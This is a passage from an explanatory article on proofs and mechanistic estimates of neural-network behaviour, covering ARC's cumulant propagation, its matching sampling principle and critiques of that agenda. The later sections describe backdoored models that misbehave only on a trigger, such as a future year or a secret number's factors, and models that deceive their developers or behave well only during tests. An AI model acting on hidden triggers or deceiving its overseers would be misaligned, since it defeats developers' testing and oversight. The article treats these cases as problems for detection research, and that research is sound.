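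They repeated the test on Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The trade-off between fewer interactions and higher reconstruction error was very similar at every size. These results are measurements of the crosscoders, not certificates, and they give little reason to expect better bounds for larger models. If each layer adds about the same amount of error, the bound gets looser as the number of layers rises.

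### What these proofs would need to improve with scale

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get nonvacuous compact proofs for much larger models. Researchers would need explanations that grow more slowly than the network, so that the proof stays much shorter than a brute-force proof. They would also need the errors from whatever the explanation leaves out to shrink faster than they compound.

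Short explanations are plausible for a network that repeats one simple rule across many neurons, as in modular addition. A language model also stores many separate facts, and an explanation has to include every fact that matters for its performance. The code lengths that Qiu and colleagues measured suggest that large language models have descriptions much shorter than their weights. But a short description does not necessarily give a short proof. Their code rebuilds the network by repeating its training, which does not help to predict the network's answers without running it.

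The second requirement is harder to meet. In the crosscoder recursion, suppose that every layer has the same Lipschitz constant K and adds the same error τ. After L layers, the bound is

τ × (K^L − 1) / (K − 1).

With K = 1.1, the bound is about 1,160τ for 50 layers and 138,000τ for 100, so this doubling of depth would require leftovers nearly 120 times smaller to keep the bound the same. If K is 1, the bound is Lτ, and halving the leftovers would be enough. This is a reason to combine compact proofs with Lipschitz-constrained training, although the constraint lowers accuracy.

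Another option is weight-sparse training, which forces most of a network's weights to be exactly zero. If each neuron receives input from only k others, a layer of n neurons has kn connections to explain instead of n². Errors also add up along fewer paths. In the earlier calculation for random linear networks, each extra layer made interval bounds looser by a factor of √(2n/π). With k randomly placed connections per neuron, the factor is at most about √(2k/π). For a width of 4,096 and 16 connections per neuron, it falls from 51 to 3.2. If k stays fixed, widening the network no longer makes each layer's bound looser.

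Weight-sparse training therefore addresses both requirements for width, but only partly for depth, because even a factor of 3.2 per layer becomes about 34,000 after nine layers. The remaining weights could also be as hard to explain as those of a dense network. A network with mostly zero weights can represent fewer functions than a dense one of the same size, so it would probably have to be larger to perform as well.

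The penalized crosscoders suggest another possible limit, which is that some computations may depend on interactions that sparsity would have to break up. On the modular addition network, reconstruction error rose sharply once the largest feature supplied more than 60% of a neuron's input, because each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine. Gross, Yip, Wu and their colleagues all worked with dense networks, so their results do not show how much sparse weights would tighten a proof.

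Labour used to be another obstacle. Gross and colleagues chose such a simple task partly because formal verification is laborious, and people have verified very few large pieces of software. AI systems now write very long machine-checked proofs, so they could do much of the work of adapting a proof to each new network. But checking a proof by machine doesn't tighten its bound. If the program returns 30%, a machine-checked version of the argument only makes it more certain that the accuracy is at least 30%.

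AI systems could tighten the bound by finding a better explanation or a better way to handle what the explanation leaves out. They could also make longer proofs practical, which would help because multiplying more of the matrices together preserves more of the cancellation between errors. This works only while the calculation remains feasible, and a large language model has too many possible inputs for brute force ever to be feasible.

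## Estimates without proof that sharpen with width

Compact proofs are loose partly because they have to allow for the possibility that leftover errors all add up. In practice, these errors mostly cancel.

Researchers can keep this cancellation if they assume, without proof, that the signs are unrelated. Their estimates can get more accurate as networks get wider, because the distribution of a sum of small unrelated terms becomes more predictable as the number of terms grows. But the assumption may be false for a particular network, and the calculation would not reveal this, so even a usually accurate estimate is not a certificate.

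### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is trying to develop a general theory of such estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the rule it starts from, which is to assume that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a relation between them, and then revise the estimate to include it.

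Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)², and there would be about 2.59 million pairs below a billion.

But if x is prime, that changes the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the estimate. If x is not a multiple of 3, x + 2 is more likely than usual to be one, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Similar corrections for larger primes bring the total to about 3.425 million, which is within 0.03% of the true count, although the calculation is not a proof.

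### Cumulant propagation

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to fully connected networks with random weights and L hidden layers of n neurons each. They drew each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The task is to estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs, given its weights.

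The usual method is to run the network on m random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by m, and each run takes about n² operations per layer. The alternative is to calculate how the distribution of the neurons' values changes from one layer to the next, without running any inputs.

The calculation describes each distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances:

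average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X, Y) is the covariance. A third-order cumulant is the part of the average of XYZ that averages and covariances do not account for, and higher orders continue the pattern. If the quantities split into two independent groups, their joint cumulant is zero. Setting an unknown cumulant to zero is therefore a way of presuming independence. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

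A linear layer transforms cumulants exactly. Each new neuron is a weighted sum of the old ones, so the covariance of two new neurons is

κ(y₁, y₂) = Σ w₁ᵢ w₂ⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the sum covers every pair of old neurons i and j. A cumulant of order k follows the same rule with k weights in each term.

This rule also shows why higher-order cumulants are small in wide random networks. Suppose the old neurons are independent. Only the n terms that repeat a single old neuron remain, and each contains k weights of size about 1/√n. With random signs, they add up to about

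√n × n^(−k/2) = n^(−(k−1)/2).

With 256 neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is about 1/16, a third-order cumulant of three different neurons is about 1/256, and a fourth-order cumulant of four different neurons is about 1/4,096. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K and mostly leaves out higher-order ones.

The activation step is approximate. With K = 2, the algorithm treats ReLU inputs as normally distributed. If an input has mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU's output has a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of about 0.341. For two such neurons, the algorithm multiplies the covariance by 1/2 × 1/2, because each ReLU is on half the time. A covariance of 1/16 becomes 1/64, or about 0.0156. This product is the first term of a Hermite expansion, and the next term, which depends on the square of the covariance, is only about 0.0003.

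The same shortcut would fail for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. Multiplying a variance of 1 by 1/4 gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and this error does not shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate the terms that repeat a neuron. For odd K, they also track one summary number from the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks widened.

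### The theorems

At a fixed depth, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/n^K. With K = 2, most of the computation is multiplying n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations per layer, as much as running the network on n inputs. Sampling would need about n² inputs to reach a squared error of 1/n², so it would take n times as many operations, ignoring constants.

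Wu and colleagues prove two theorems for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, independent normal weights and polynomial activation functions. The first shows that the basic algorithm can match the average squared error of m samples in about mn² operations, the same as sampling takes, provided m grows no faster than some power of n. The second shows that if m is at least about n², a version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs only about mn operations, a factor of n fewer. Both results leave out constants that may depend on depth, so they guarantee that the faster algorithm beats sampling once the network is wide enough, but they don't specify the width required.

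ReLUs are not polynomials, so the theorems do not strictly cover the networks in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs would extend to other activation functions with more work.

### Experiments and rare events

They tested the algorithms on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, these algorithms reached the same squared error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

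The compact versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, but with eight layers they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

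The method also works for some events that are too rare to estimate by sampling. If an event has probability p, the squared error from m samples is about p/m, while a guess of zero has a squared error of p², so sampling is worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/m. Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating such probabilities from a model and a mathematically specified input distribution.

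To test this, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, about a hundredth of the probability below which sampling is worse than guessing zero. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

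The algorithm can do this because it estimates the shape of the distribution and calculates how much of it lies beyond the threshold. This works in a wide random network because the distribution is close to normal. But a failure introduced by training may not be detectable from that overall shape. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

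Earlier tests on trained networks were less encouraging. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025) found that importance sampling did better on small transformers than activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's approach. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for having searched. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to rare cases.

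### Width against depth

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a share of the output's variance, is at most

c × (L/n)^K,

where c depends only on K. They base the dependence on depth on an informal analysis, and measurements at width 256 roughly agree with it. The table shows the value of (L/n)² for several networks, which is the conjectured limit for K = 2 without the constant.

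| Hidden layers | Width | (L/n)² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1/4,096 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 1/65,536 |
| 8 | 256 | 1/1,024 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 1/4,096 |
| 32 | 256 | 1/64 |

With K = 2 and four hidden layers, increasing the width from 256 to 1,024 cuts the squared error 16-fold and the typical error fourfold. The parameter count rises about 16-fold, so the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters.

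By the earlier calculation for random linear networks, the same widening makes worst-case intervals about 16 times looser, because a network with four hidden layers has five weight matrices. Both effects come from adding n terms with random signs. Interval propagation has to ignore the cancellation between these terms, while cumulant propagation relies on it. The intervals also cover every input in a box, whereas the estimate covers only the average.

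Depth has the opposite effect. Doubling the number of layers at a fixed width multiplies the conjectured limit by four when K = 2, and if depth grows in proportion to width, the limit does not fall. The error from sampling does not increase with depth. ARC describes matching sampling in networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem.

In May 2026, ARC opened a contest to find better algorithms. ARC said its own methods "break down as the depth grows", but it expected the best entries to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, allowed any method, including sampling, within a computing budget. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. For the second, which closed on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16. This reduced L/n from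 1/8 to 1/64, making the problem much better suited to cumulant propagation.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC hopes that similar methods will work for any network, including trained ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. For every architecture, there should be an estimator that can match sampling for any choice of parameters, given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of parameters. For every number of samples m, the estimator must

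- take no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on m inputs;
- have an average squared error no larger than m random samples would give;
- work mechanistically, meaning that it derives its answer from the network's structure.

The explanation could simply state the answer. To prevent this, the principle divides the network's input into two parts. The estimator receives a random value for the first part and has to estimate the average output over the second. An explanation of limited length cannot list the answers for every possible value of the first part.

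ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC illustrates this with a function that equals +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. The task is to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose that 55 of 100 randomly chosen numbers give +1 and 45 give −1, for a sum of 10. Sampling would divide this sum by 100 and estimate the average as 0.1. A mechanistic estimator would treat the unexamined values as cancelling out, so it would divide the sum by 2³⁰ and get almost exactly zero.

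The mechanistic answer is much closer to the truth. It also has a theoretical basis in the Riemann hypothesis, which implies that the sum of these values grows little faster than the square root of how many there are, much as it would for coin tosses. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

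ARC argues for the general principle on the grounds that a result too surprising to be chance must have a reason. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, and a simple calculation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, which makes their results correlated, and an explanation could include this fact. Alternatively, the output might depend on only 10 of the bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations might happen to give 1. The explanation would identify the 10 bits, and the estimator could check every combination. If there were time to check only 512, it could treat the rest as evenly split, which would still be slightly better than sampling.

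Structure can also save far more computation than this. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating each condition's probability separately would take about three million.

One objection is that simple random sampling is a weak standard, because statisticians have much better sampling methods. ARC's researchers reply that the principle should cover those methods too. Such a method is itself a computation that takes random numbers as input, so one can treat it as the network and apply the principle to it. This reply is sound if the principle is true for all computations, but it provides no evidence that the principle is that general.

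The evidence so far comes from random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match or beat sampling on several of them, such as counting the solutions to random logic puzzles. The methods trail sampling by more when estimating the permanent (a quantity similar to the determinant) of random matrices of zeros and ones.

### From random networks to trained ones

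The theorems of Wu and colleagues bound the average error over random weights, so they do not certify any particular network. Even with known constants, they would bound only the fraction of random networks with large errors. For example, at most 1% could have a squared error more than 100 times the average. A developer can check an estimate of ordinary performance by sampling, but cannot check an estimate for an event too rare to appear in the samples.

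Training also removes the randomness that keeps the ignored cumulants small. In a random layer, the n terms in the covariance of two neurons have unrelated signs, so they add up to about 1/√n. If training aligns the two neurons' weights, the terms have the same sign and can add up to about 1, however wide the layer is. Higher-order cumulants can grow the same way, and nothing guarantees that the algorithm tracks the largest ones.

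This can happen even in a network with one hidden layer, where the first-layer weights are random and only the second layer is trained. ARC does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work there. Its researchers have a partial solution in which the explanation includes tables of numbers that summarize the trained layer. The remaining difficulty is adding up the many terms these tables produce, which so far is feasible only when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input.

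Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network. They applied gradient descent to an estimate of the difference between a random "teacher" network 16 neurons wide and a "student" network 8 neurons wide. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random.

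ARC's proposed solution is to build the explanation during training and update it after each step. ARC described the full plan in 2026:

1. Monitor training and record new structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for the estimator.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure on a relevant distribution of inputs.
4. Train the model to reduce that probability.

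Watching the training process may be essential, because a finished network's weights could in principle hide its structure the way scrambled code can hide a program's. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what running it reveals.

ARC currently guesses that the advice should resemble a compressed description of the network, so that the weights look like a typical random draw from a more structured distribution. But ARC says it does not yet fully understand any nontrivial example. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain uninterpreted.

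### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

The most detailed published criticism is *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a series of posts by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025. ARC recommends the series to its readers.

Matolcsi's main concern is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training data. Researchers have to accept this as a brute fact when they explain the model. But if they also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well when asked to, they cannot use the explanation to detect a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the two cases.

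In 2026, ARC's researchers replied that the explanation should take only facts about the data as given and derive from them everything the network computes. It should also prefer simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", to claims like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This separates what can be assumed from what must be derived more clearly than ARC had before, but nobody has tested it on a network trained on real data. It also makes the rest of the plan more ambitious, because the explanation now has to account for all of the network's computation.

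A related objection is that a search for explanations could waste compute on the wrong ones. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that favors deeper explanations might use its compute to rediscover gravity and never explain why the model deceives its developers. ARC's researchers now think they can avoid choosing which explanations to prioritize. They want one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that describes the structure training has created. The estimator would work out unstructured details only when a question requires them.

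Matolcsi also doubts that estimates of low probabilities would catch a model that misbehaves only when it receives a particular signal. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of a specific 2,048-bit number that nobody can currently factor. Any distribution of test inputs that developers could write down would give those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehavior would be so close to zero that training to reduce it would hardly change the model. ARC accepts that this case requires a more sophisticated method, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

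This objection applies however accurate the estimates are. A wider network might make the probability easier to calculate, but the calculation would still miss the danger if the input distribution gave almost no weight to the signal.
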